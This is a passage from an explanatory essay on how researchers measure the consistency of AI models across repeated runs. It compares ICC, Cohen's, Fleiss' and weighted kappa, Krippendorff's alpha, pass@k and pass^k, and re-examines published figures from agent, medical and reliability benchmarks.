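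The choice between one run and an average can matter more. The ICC for an average of *k* runs is *B* / (*B* + *W*/*k*), which is higher than the single-run value whenever *B* is above zero and the runs vary at all. For ten runs, *Business Arena*'s 0.626 becomes 0.94. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in models that read images, measures agreement between runs with this form. The averaged form suits a study that ranks models by their average over several runs, but it overstates consistency for a system whose users will see one output each.

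In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research* (2025), Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues put 45 questions about anatomy images to ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, typically a day apart. The averaged ICCs for factual accuracy were 0.770 and 0.505, which they labeled good and moderate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.625 and 0.338 on the same data. Most of the difference between the two coefficients comes from averaging. An averaged ICC of *R* over two runs corresponds to a single-run value of *R* / (2 − *R*), so 0.770 and 0.505 become 0.626 and 0.338.

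### Kappa and alpha

An ICC needs numbers that it is meaningful to average. For categories, such as the chosen option in a multiple-choice question, researchers usually report a kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two runs:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the runs match. To get *p*ₑ, the researcher multiplies the share of items that run 1 put in a category by the share that run 2 put in it, and adds up these products over all categories.

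Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two runs. Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs of runs that match on an item, averaged over all items, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each category across all runs. Systems A and B both have 60% right and 40% wrong, so *p*ₑ is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52, for both. Every pair matches for A, so its kappa is 1. For B, four of the ten pairs match on each item, so its kappa is (0.4 − 0.52) / 0.48, or −0.25, the same as its ICC. With right-or-wrong scores, kappa and the ICC are always close when there are many items.

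In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave two models four Chinese medical laboratory exam papers three times, at least a day apart. The second exam paper had 991 questions.

| Second paper | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right all three times | 880 | 817 |
| Wrong once | 23 | 38 |
| Wrong twice | 28 | 47 |
| Wrong all three times | 60 | 89 |
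| Accuracy over all runs | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Matching pairs of runs | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Matches expected by chance | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.784 | 0.754 |

The matches are almost perfect partly because two runs with over 90% right would mostly match even if their errors fell on unrelated questions. The kappas allow for that and are still fairly high. Much of the consistency is repeated error, as the 60 questions that DeepSeek-R1 always got wrong account for 180 of its 259 wrong answers. The counts in the table reproduce the published kappas, so the kappas were evidently calculated from right-or-wrong marks. A model that chose three different wrong options for a question would therefore count as perfectly consistent on it. Niu and colleagues also warn that the questions were public and had probably been in the models' training data.

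Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike. That is a poor fit for ordered categories such as medical urgency, where "emergency" against "same day" is a smaller disagreement than "emergency" against "stay at home". Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a cost:

κ_w = 1 − (average cost observed) / (average cost expected by chance).

The penalty for a disagreement is often the number of steps between the two categories, or that number squared. On a five-level scale, squaring makes a disagreement between the two ends count 16 times as much as one between neighbours, so a study should state which penalties it used.

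Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average difference between two scores of the same item and *D*ₑ is the average difference between any two scores in the data set. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference, so alpha can handle categories, ranks or numbers. It also works when some runs are missing. For System B, 60% of the pairs within an item differ, compared with 50% of all pairs among the 25 scores, which gives an alpha of −0.2. This value differs slightly from kappa because alpha never pairs a score with itself.

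| Scores | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Categories, two runs | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, three or more runs | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered categories, two runs | weighted kappa |
| Numbers such as marks out of 100 | ICC |
| Any of these, with some runs missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

### When the items hardly differ

All of these coefficients depend on the spread of the items. If a system is right 90% of the time on every item and its runs are independent, two runs will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. But every item has the same success rate, so *B* is zero and the ICC should be around zero. Under the conventional labels, where anything below 0.5 is poor, this system would rank far below System A, which always fails on two items out of five. If the 90% system improved until it was always right, its ICC would be undefined.

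A test-retest coefficient can be low because the items being scored differ little from one another. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it can be severe. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a model used as a grader and held its error rate at 4.72%. Changing only how much the graded answers differed moved a related reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The same caution applies to *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in which differences between scenarios explained from almost none to 31% of the variation in scores. Scores varied more between runs than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. The cause could be erratic agents or scenarios of similar difficulty, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

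The ICC can mislead badly, as a study of childhood obesity advice shows. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models six questions about a child's obesity risk, three times each, and two doctors scored each answer from 0 to 5. The ICCs ranged from −0.400 for DeepSeek to 0.429 for Gemini, and Wang and colleagues concluded that reproducibility was limited overall. The models' average scores, between 1.44 and 3.00, were not near the maximum, but scores varied little from question to question.

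The published averages, standard deviations and pass rates are detailed enough to work out the individual scores of the two extreme models. Within each cell, the three scores are in ascending order:

| Question | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| General risk | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Diet | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Physical activity | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sleep | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Mental health | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
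| Genetics | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Matching pairs of runs | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| ICC | −0.400 | 0.429 |

DeepSeek had the lowest ICC of the seven models, even though 16 of its 18 answers received the same score. Gemini's scores changed between runs on four of the six questions, yet it had the highest ICC. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's near-uniform scores make its estimate unstable, but a reader who saw only the coefficients would wrongly conclude that Gemini's scores were steadier than DeepSeek's.

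Kappa has the same weakness. When the two doctors checked 126 answers for stigmatising language, both passed every one. Observed agreement and expected chance agreement were therefore both 100%, which left kappa undefined.

Reporting plain agreement next to the coefficient makes the problem visible. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which had models answer survey questions as invented people, reports the ICC together with the exact agreement between repetitions and the share of cases in which all three answers were identical. It also reports the two variances separately.

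### Agents on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest test of the ICC on agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, running most items 64 times. They used the 165 questions of GAIA, which require reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. In October 2025 they compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, both with web search, and tested several other models on a smaller scale.

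*W* follows from the published values of *B* and the ICC. For right-or-wrong scores, two runs of the same item agree with an average probability of 1 − 2*W*. The last column lists this probability.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | *B* | *W* | ICC | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 | 84% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 | 89% |
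| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 | 88% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 | 87% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 | 91% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 | 81% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.735 | 87% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.496 | 82% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often. GPT-4o's runs agreed more because it failed nearly every time. GPT-5 could answer some of the questions and not others, which made *B* more than eight times as large and raised the ICC. The variances are therefore evidence against Mustahsan and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-5 succeeds or fails more predictably on these questions. At level 2 the ICC also rose, but agreement between runs barely changed. The runs became steadier only at level 1.

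On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but had a much lower ICC, at 0.496. Most of the fall happened because the questions differed less in difficulty for GPT-5. If *B* had stayed at GPT-4o's level, GPT-5's ICC would have been 0.66. Mustahsan and colleagues take the low ICC to mean that GPT-5's answers were the least stable. Its runs did agree less often than GPT-4o's, but this explains only the smaller part of the fall.

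Small differences in ICC are even less useful to a buyer. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.745 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.756, and the paper cites this as a sign that better performance brings unpredictability. The implied agreement between two runs was 87% for GPT-5 and 88% for Claude. Qwen3-235B had a lower ICC, 0.736, yet two of its runs agreed about 94% of the time, mostly because it got only 13% of answers right.

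The paper's advice on replacing one component of an agent with another is that "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves." Suppose an update to System A raises its two failing items from never right to right half the time and leaves the other three perfect. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The success rates are now 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.06, and the within-item variance averages 0.1 over the five items. The ICC therefore falls from 1 to 0.06 / 0.16, or 0.375. (Dividing by four instead of five when calculating *B*, as the sample formula does, gives 0.43.) The rule would reject the update even though no item got worse.

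The rule addresses a real concern, because a component that always fails on the same items is easier to plan around than one that fails half the time. An engineer could, for example, send those items to a person. But the engineer can see this difference in the success rates of the individual items. Whether a gain is due to luck depends instead on the uncertainty in the accuracy figures. On the hardest GAIA questions, the paper's 95% confidence intervals were 1% to 12% for GPT-4o and 28% to 60% for GPT-5, so the gain is convincing without the ICC.

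Mustahsan and colleagues' proposal to use the ICC as a tiebreaker between equally accurate agents is better justified. Accuracy determines the total variance of right-or-wrong scores, so if two systems are equally accurate on the same items, the one with the higher ICC varies less from run to run. This is why the coefficient works for Systems A and B.

The paper also overestimates *B*, because its formula takes the variance of the item averages without subtracting the noise left after averaging, *W*/*k*. This hardly matters with 64 runs, but with few runs it inflates the ICC. If all items were equally hard, the formula would give an ICC of about 1 / (*k* + 1), which is 0.33 for two runs, when the correct value is zero. *Business Arena* subtracts this noise, as does *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of how agents' scores vary between configurations.

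The missing subtraction explains most of a pattern that the paper attributes to regression to the mean. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 2, the reported ICC was 0.706 with two runs, 0.689 with four and 0.675 with eight, before settling at 0.662. Adding *W*/*k* to the 64-run estimate of *B*, after removing that estimate's own small share of noise, predicts 0.709, 0.687 and 0.674. The predictions are less accurate at level 3, which has only 26 questions. For two runs, the predicted value is 0.48 and the reported value was 0.43. The paper recommends at least 32 runs for complex reasoning because these figures settle slowly, so the recommendation reflects the formula more than the agents. A corrected estimate from a few runs would still be noisy, but it wouldn't be consistently too high.

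### Two medical studies from 2026

Medical researchers often report test-retest coefficients alongside quality. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026 and repeated them about ten days later. Two lung specialists judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable, without knowing which model had written it. They later compared each pair of answers and called it consistent if both would lead the patient to do the same thing.

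| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable, second round | 86.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Clinically consistent pairs | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Kappa, acceptable or not | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Weighted kappa, urgency level | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The most accurate model was also the most consistent on every measure. The kappas for acceptability don't quite match the published counts. ChatGPT had 132 acceptable answers in one round and 130 in the other, which can produce a kappa of 0.76 or 0.82 but not the reported 0.78. Errors of this size wouldn't change the models' ranking.

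Xiao and colleagues warn that both answers in a consistent pair can be bad. ChatGPT had 141 consistent pairs but only 130 acceptable answers in the second round, so at least 11 of its consistent pairs included an unacceptable answer. The minimum is 14 for Gemini and 19 for Grok. The researchers used the public websites and could not rule out changes to the models between rounds, so the coefficients reflect any such changes as well as random variation.

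In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) found that consistency did not correspond to quality. They gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, containing 270 known problems, and repeated the test 24 hours later.

| Model | Problems found | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 70.4% | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek | 64.8% | 0.909 |
| Qwen | 56.7% | 0.839 |
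| Doubao | 52.2% | 0.818 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 45.2% | 0.936 |

The study tested ChatGPT using an old, small model. The model got more than half of the problems wrong but had the second-highest ICC, and the study rates its stability as excellent.

Even the high ICCs need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues do not say which form of ICC they used. Their main analysis scores each prescription by the number of problems found, and if the ICC uses the same scores, two features of the design would raise it. First, prescriptions with more problems can score higher, so the prescriptions differ widely before any model reads them. Second, a count stays the same when a model finds one problem in place of another on a repeat run. The totals of kept records in the literature-screening study hid substitutions in the same way.

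## Success rates over repeated runs

An ICC gives a buyer little idea of how often a system will actually work. Success rates over several runs of the same item come closer, and testers of agents commonly use two of them. One, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run of an item succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for that item

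pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A test's score is the average over its items. When *k* is 1, both formulas give *p*, and the average is plain accuracy, which papers often label pass@1.

Pass@k suits someone who can check the outputs and pick the best. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run them all against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Without the tests or another way to recognise a working version, the programmer would have to pick one at random, and the success rate would fall to the model's single-run accuracy. Pass^k suits someone who has to rely on every output, such as a shop whose agent issues refunds that nobody reviews.

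Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code-writing models, and pass^k to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. According to Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025), τ-bench's main finding was that an agent with 60% accuracy may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks over repeated trials.

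### Estimating both from the same runs

Testers don't know *p*, but they can estimate both measures from *n* runs of an item, *c* of which succeeded. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* runs at random. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to do this. Of those groups, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures, so the estimates for the item are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

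pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

A group larger than the number of successes can't consist only of successes, so C(*c*, *k*) is zero when *c* is less than *k*. Likewise, the number of groups consisting only of failures is zero when there are fewer than *k* failures.

System B got each item right in three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of those runs, three contain two successes, so its pass^2 is 0.3, and one contains two failures, so its pass@2 is 0.9. System A always gave the same result on an item, so its scores stay the same however many runs are drawn.

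| *k* | System A: pass@k | System A: pass^k | System B: pass@k | System B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Either measure separates the two systems once *k* reaches 2, whereas accuracy does not. B is better for someone with a good checker and five attempts, while A is better for someone who needs the same job done correctly every night, as long as they don't use it for items 4 and 5.

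B's estimates of 1 and 0 in the last row are slightly too extreme, because there is only one way to draw five runs from five. If each of B's runs had an independent 60% chance of success, its pass@5 would be 99% and its pass^5 would be 8%.

### Eight successes in ten runs

That coarseness can mislead when the estimator is applied to a single task. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The estimator gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which they interpret as the chance that eight consecutive users will all have a good experience. But if each run independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

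The 2.2% is the chance that eight runs picked at random from the ten recorded ones all succeed, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight avoids both failures. But each real user gets a new run, and if the true success rate is 80%, eight new runs will all succeed 16.8% of the time.

The estimator is still the right tool for a test with many items. Suppose a tester runs a large number of items ten times each, and every item has a true success rate of 80%, so that the correct pass^8 is 16.8%:

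| Successes in ten runs | Share of items | Estimator | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all items | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The estimator is badly off for most items, but its errors cancel on average. Raising the observed success rate to a power gives more sensible values for a single item, but the results are too high on average because good luck raises them more than bad luck lowers them. A benchmark should therefore use the estimator, while someone with a single task can use the second method as a rough forecast. The forecast is very rough here because eight successes in ten runs are compatible with true success rates from about 49% to 94%, and the eighth powers of those rates range from 0.3% to 63%.

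Agarwal and colleagues' results show how much one failed run can change the estimate of pass^8. They tested a customer-support agent based on GPT-5.2 with several simulated customers who had different personalities, running it 16 times on each task with each customer. When the task was to check whether a payment qualified for a refund, accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 depending on the customer, and pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. One extra failed run accounts for that whole range, because the estimate is 0.50 with one failure in 16 runs and 0.23 with two.

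### Why uneven difficulty raises pass^k

Estimating pass^k by raising a benchmark's overall accuracy to the power *k*, without repeated runs, generally gives too low a figure. Let *m* be the accuracy, which is the average of *p* over the items. For two runs, pass^2 is the average of *p*², which by the definition of variance equals *m*² plus the variance of *p* between items.

For larger *k*, draw the curve *p*ᵏ and the straight line that touches it at *m*. The curve bends upwards, so it never falls below the line:

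*p*ᵏ ≥ *m*ᵏ + *k* *m*ᵏ⁻¹ (*p* − *m*).

Averaging both sides over the items removes the last term, because *p* − *m* averages to zero. What remains is that average pass^k is at least *m*ᵏ. For *k* of 2 or more, the two are equal only if every item sits at the point where the line touches the curve, which means that all items are equally hard. (This holds for the true rates. An estimate can fall below *m*ᵏ by chance, as System B's pass^2 of 0.3 does against 0.36.)

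The excess is closely related to the coefficients in the previous section. For right-or-wrong scores, Fleiss' kappa equals

κ = (pass^2 − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

For System B this is (0.3 − 0.36) / 0.24, or −0.25, the same value as before.

Accuracy to the power *k* gives the chance that *k* users, each with their own randomly picked item, all get a right answer. For five users of System A, that chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all five bring the same randomly picked item, the chance is 60%. Pass^k describes only the second situation, which is another problem with reading it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, since real customers mostly want different things.

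Gupta notes that for a single task with independent runs, pass^k is the success rate to the power *k*, and attributes departures from this formula to runs that influence one another. A benchmark average can differ from the formula even when runs are independent, because some tasks are harder than others. If all of τ-bench's tasks had been equally hard, 60% accuracy would have given a pass^k of 22% over three trials and 8% over five.

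### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. They argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how often it gets simple things wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

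The team began with 500 pilot prompts, taken from social media posts about AI blunders, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow types. They wrote new "seed" prompts, each aimed at one skill. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to be surprising. It also had to cause at least one error when five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried it four times in May and June 2026. This left 321 seeds.

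The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). At least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly. Seventy-nine families combine text with images, and 57 use only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that companies can't train models on them.

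The main score, family pass^4, combines repeated runs with variants. As Faisal describes it, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Without web search or code, the models answered each prompt six times, so the score presumably averages over the ways of choosing four runs from six, as the estimator above does.

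Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model solves a family at least once. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text.

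Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a few families. This is better for users than the same errors spread evenly, because they can learn which kinds of question to avoid.

The results also don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that the human raters were 90.8% accurate on a single attempt. Getting all 16 answers right can't be more likely than getting a single one right, so if the raters did about as well on the variants as on the seeds, their family pass^4 could be at most 90.8%, which is below Astra's score.

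### What choosing failed prompts does to the score

Every family grew from a prompt that some model had failed, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that all five models got right every time, which are presumably common in everyday use. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on one try can still fail most multi-step tasks as small errors build up. The arithmetic is sound, since 23 independent steps at 97% each would all succeed slightly less than half of the time. But the 97% is accuracy on prompts selected for causing failures, and an ordinary step in a task may be much less likely to fail, or more likely if the task is hard.

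Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing for faults from testing for reliability in a particular use. Tests that represent the intended use may find fewer new faults but give stronger evidence about reliability. Humanity's First Exam is mostly a fault-finding test. It gives good evidence that leading models still have weak spots in simple visual tasks, but weak evidence about how often a given user will encounter one.

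The filter was also fairly loose, because a seed passed if it caused even one error in 20 runs (four on each of five models). A prompt that every model gets right 97% of the time would still pass 46% of the time. The filter does, however, favour prompts that models get wrong more often.

Selection could also affect the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that target Gemini's and Claude's weaknesses than GPT's, which may have helped OpenAI's models slightly.

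### Mixing repetition with variation

Combining runs and variants in one score makes sense for a user who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with a whole kind of question. It makes the failures harder to interpret. Compare two invented families, each with 75% accuracy:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average pass^4 per prompt | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
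| One variant always fails | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Every prompt sometimes fails | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 1% |

In the first family, repeating a prompt never changes the result, and one variant causes all the failures. In the second, the wording makes no difference, but results vary from run to run. Family pass^4 is practically zero for both, while per-prompt pass^4, which Kelly and colleagues also use, distinguishes them. That makes per-prompt pass^4 the more useful figure to start with for anyone interested in repeated runs.

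Gupta avoids the problem by measuring repetition and rewording separately, and also measures the effect of faults such as tool timeouts. The models are old and the experiment is small, with 20 tasks and two runs per setting. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the tasks and added distracting details. On travel bookings without tool faults, accuracy was 87.5% and pass^2 was 75%. That is the lowest pass^2 possible at that accuracy, so no booking task failed both runs. The failures therefore all came from inconsistency, which a combined score would have hidden.

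### Agents that operate a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied why runs differ using OSWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% every time, so its results varied between runs on about 42% of the tasks.

To compare two settings, such as vague and clear instructions, they matched the results task by task and applied two statistical tests. McNemar's test looks only at whether the agent solves a task in every run. If *g* tasks go from unsteady or unsolved to always solved, and *l* tasks go the other way, the statistic is

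χ² = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*).

If gains and losses were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 30 gains and 10 losses it is 10, which is convincing evidence of a difference. With 120 gains and 100 losses, the net gain is still 20, but the statistic is only 1.8, because a difference of 20 could easily arise by chance among 220 changes. Comparing only the two pass^k scores would not distinguish these cases.

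McNemar's test doesn't count an improvement from one success in three runs to two, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does. It takes the change in the number of successes for each task, drops the tasks that didn't change and ranks the others by the size of the change. It then adds up the ranks separately for improvements and declines. If the new setting made no difference, the two totals should be similar.

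The first experiment removed sampling randomness by running three small open agents at temperature zero, with the kind of repeatable kernels described earlier. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing randomness can make an agent repeat its failures as well as its successes, so it doesn't guarantee a higher pass^3.

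More surprisingly, the runs still differed. If all three runs of each task had ended the same way, pass^3 would have equalled accuracy, but Qwen's accuracy was higher, at 29.3%. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer rather than the model, for example because a window opened a moment later. Even cosmetic changes to the screen affected one of the larger agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass^3 fell significantly, from 61.2% to 55.7%. The changes for GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 were not significant.

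Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what the automatic grader would check. In a separate experiment, they kept the original wording but allowed the agent up to five retries after a failure. Either the agent was told only that it had failed, or a language model playing the user explained what it had got wrong.

| Agent | Setting | Accuracy | pass^3 | Always-solved tasks, gains minus losses |
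|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 57.6% | 45.4% | |
| | Clearer instructions | 68.1% | 57.6% | +48 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 64.5% | 55.7% | +41 |
| | Retries with feedback | 73.0% | 63.2% | +68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 70.2% | 61.2% | |
| | Clearer instructions | 73.1% | 67.3% | +22 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 73.2% | 66.8% | +20 |
| | Retries with feedback | 77.4% | 70.6% | +34 |
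| Kimi 2.5 | Original | 50.8% | 35.7% | |
| | Clearer instructions | 55.5% | 38.2% | +9 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 62.3% | 49.6% | +50 |
| | Retries with feedback | 72.7% | 63.4% | +100 |

All of the net gains are statistically significant except Kimi's +9, although the Wilcoxon test did find a significant improvement for Kimi. GPT-5 did better in one attempt with clear instructions than with up to five retries without an explanation, which suggests that some of its apparent unreliability came from guessing what the task meant.

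These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user could get. The clearer instructions drew on the grader's own code, and the retries relied on the grader to report each failure. Without those reports, a user who can't tell whether a task has succeeded wouldn't know when to retry.

A final experiment started with the clearer instructions and used earlier runs to write a plan for later ones. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's score fell significantly after one round, from 67.3% to 63.2%, and had mostly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for solving tasks with code made its mistakes harder for the feedback system to detect.

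### One score for two properties

Kimi's pass^3 improved with clearer instructions and improved again with a plan from earlier runs, but for different reasons.

| Kimi 2.5 | Accuracy | pass^3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15.1 points |
| Clearer instructions | 55.5% | 38.2% | 17.3 points |
| Clearer instructions and a plan | 56.7% | 43.5% | 13.2 points |

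With three runs per task, the difference in the last column is the part of accuracy that comes from tasks the agent solved only once or twice. Clearer instructions raised accuracy more than pass^3, so Kimi succeeded more often, but more of its success came from tasks it didn't solve every time. The plan raised pass^3 by 5.3 points but hardly changed accuracy, so the gain was mostly in consistency. Someone who saw only the pass^3 column might think Kimi had become more consistent both times.

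Pass^k rises when a system becomes more accurate and also when its successes are more concentrated on the same items, so a single value isn't enough to tell which is lacking. System A has a pass^5 of 0.6 because it always solves three items and never solves the other two. A system with an independent 90.3% chance of success on every item would have the same pass^5. Retrying with a good checker would fix nearly all of the second system's failures and none of System A's. Systems B and C both have a pass^5 of zero, although B is right in most of its runs and C gives the same wrong answer to an item on every run.

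## Separating consistency from accuracy

Neither pass^k nor the ICC measures consistency alone, and researchers have tried several ways to build a score that does. None of their scores is entirely independent of accuracy, because a system that is nearly always right can rarely give conflicting answers.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

One approach measures ordinary agreement, but separates agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that audit hospital records. For example, an agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's real, anonymised record and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, missing data, or medically ambiguous.

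If agreement is the share of cases in which all *k* runs return the same verdict, then

agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict every time.

The researchers ran five systems three times on each of 148 cases.

| System | Accuracy | Same right verdict (pass^3) | Same wrong verdict | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
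| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 15.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were slightly more consistent than GPT-5.5's (78.4% versus 77.0%), but only because Sol repeated more wrong verdicts. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict three times, that verdict was wrong 30% of the time.

In Chatrath and colleagues' counts, cases with the same wrong verdict every time account for 48% of GPT-5.5's wrong verdicts and 64% of Sol's, with the other systems in between. Asking three times would therefore give no warning of roughly half of the errors. These counts support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the systems mostly repeat their errors, so repeating a query will not reveal them.

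Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The key came mostly from a vote among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had detailed criteria for each verdict. Clinicians who checked a sample disagreed with the key on 6 of 70 cases. The same three models had the lowest rates of repeated wrong verdicts, so the key may favour them a little. An unusually large share of the 148 cases cannot be settled from the records, which makes this set harder than the full benchmark.

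For Systems A, B and C, the split looks like this:

| | All runs right | Same wrong answer every time | Results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| System B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| System C | 0% | 100% | 0% |

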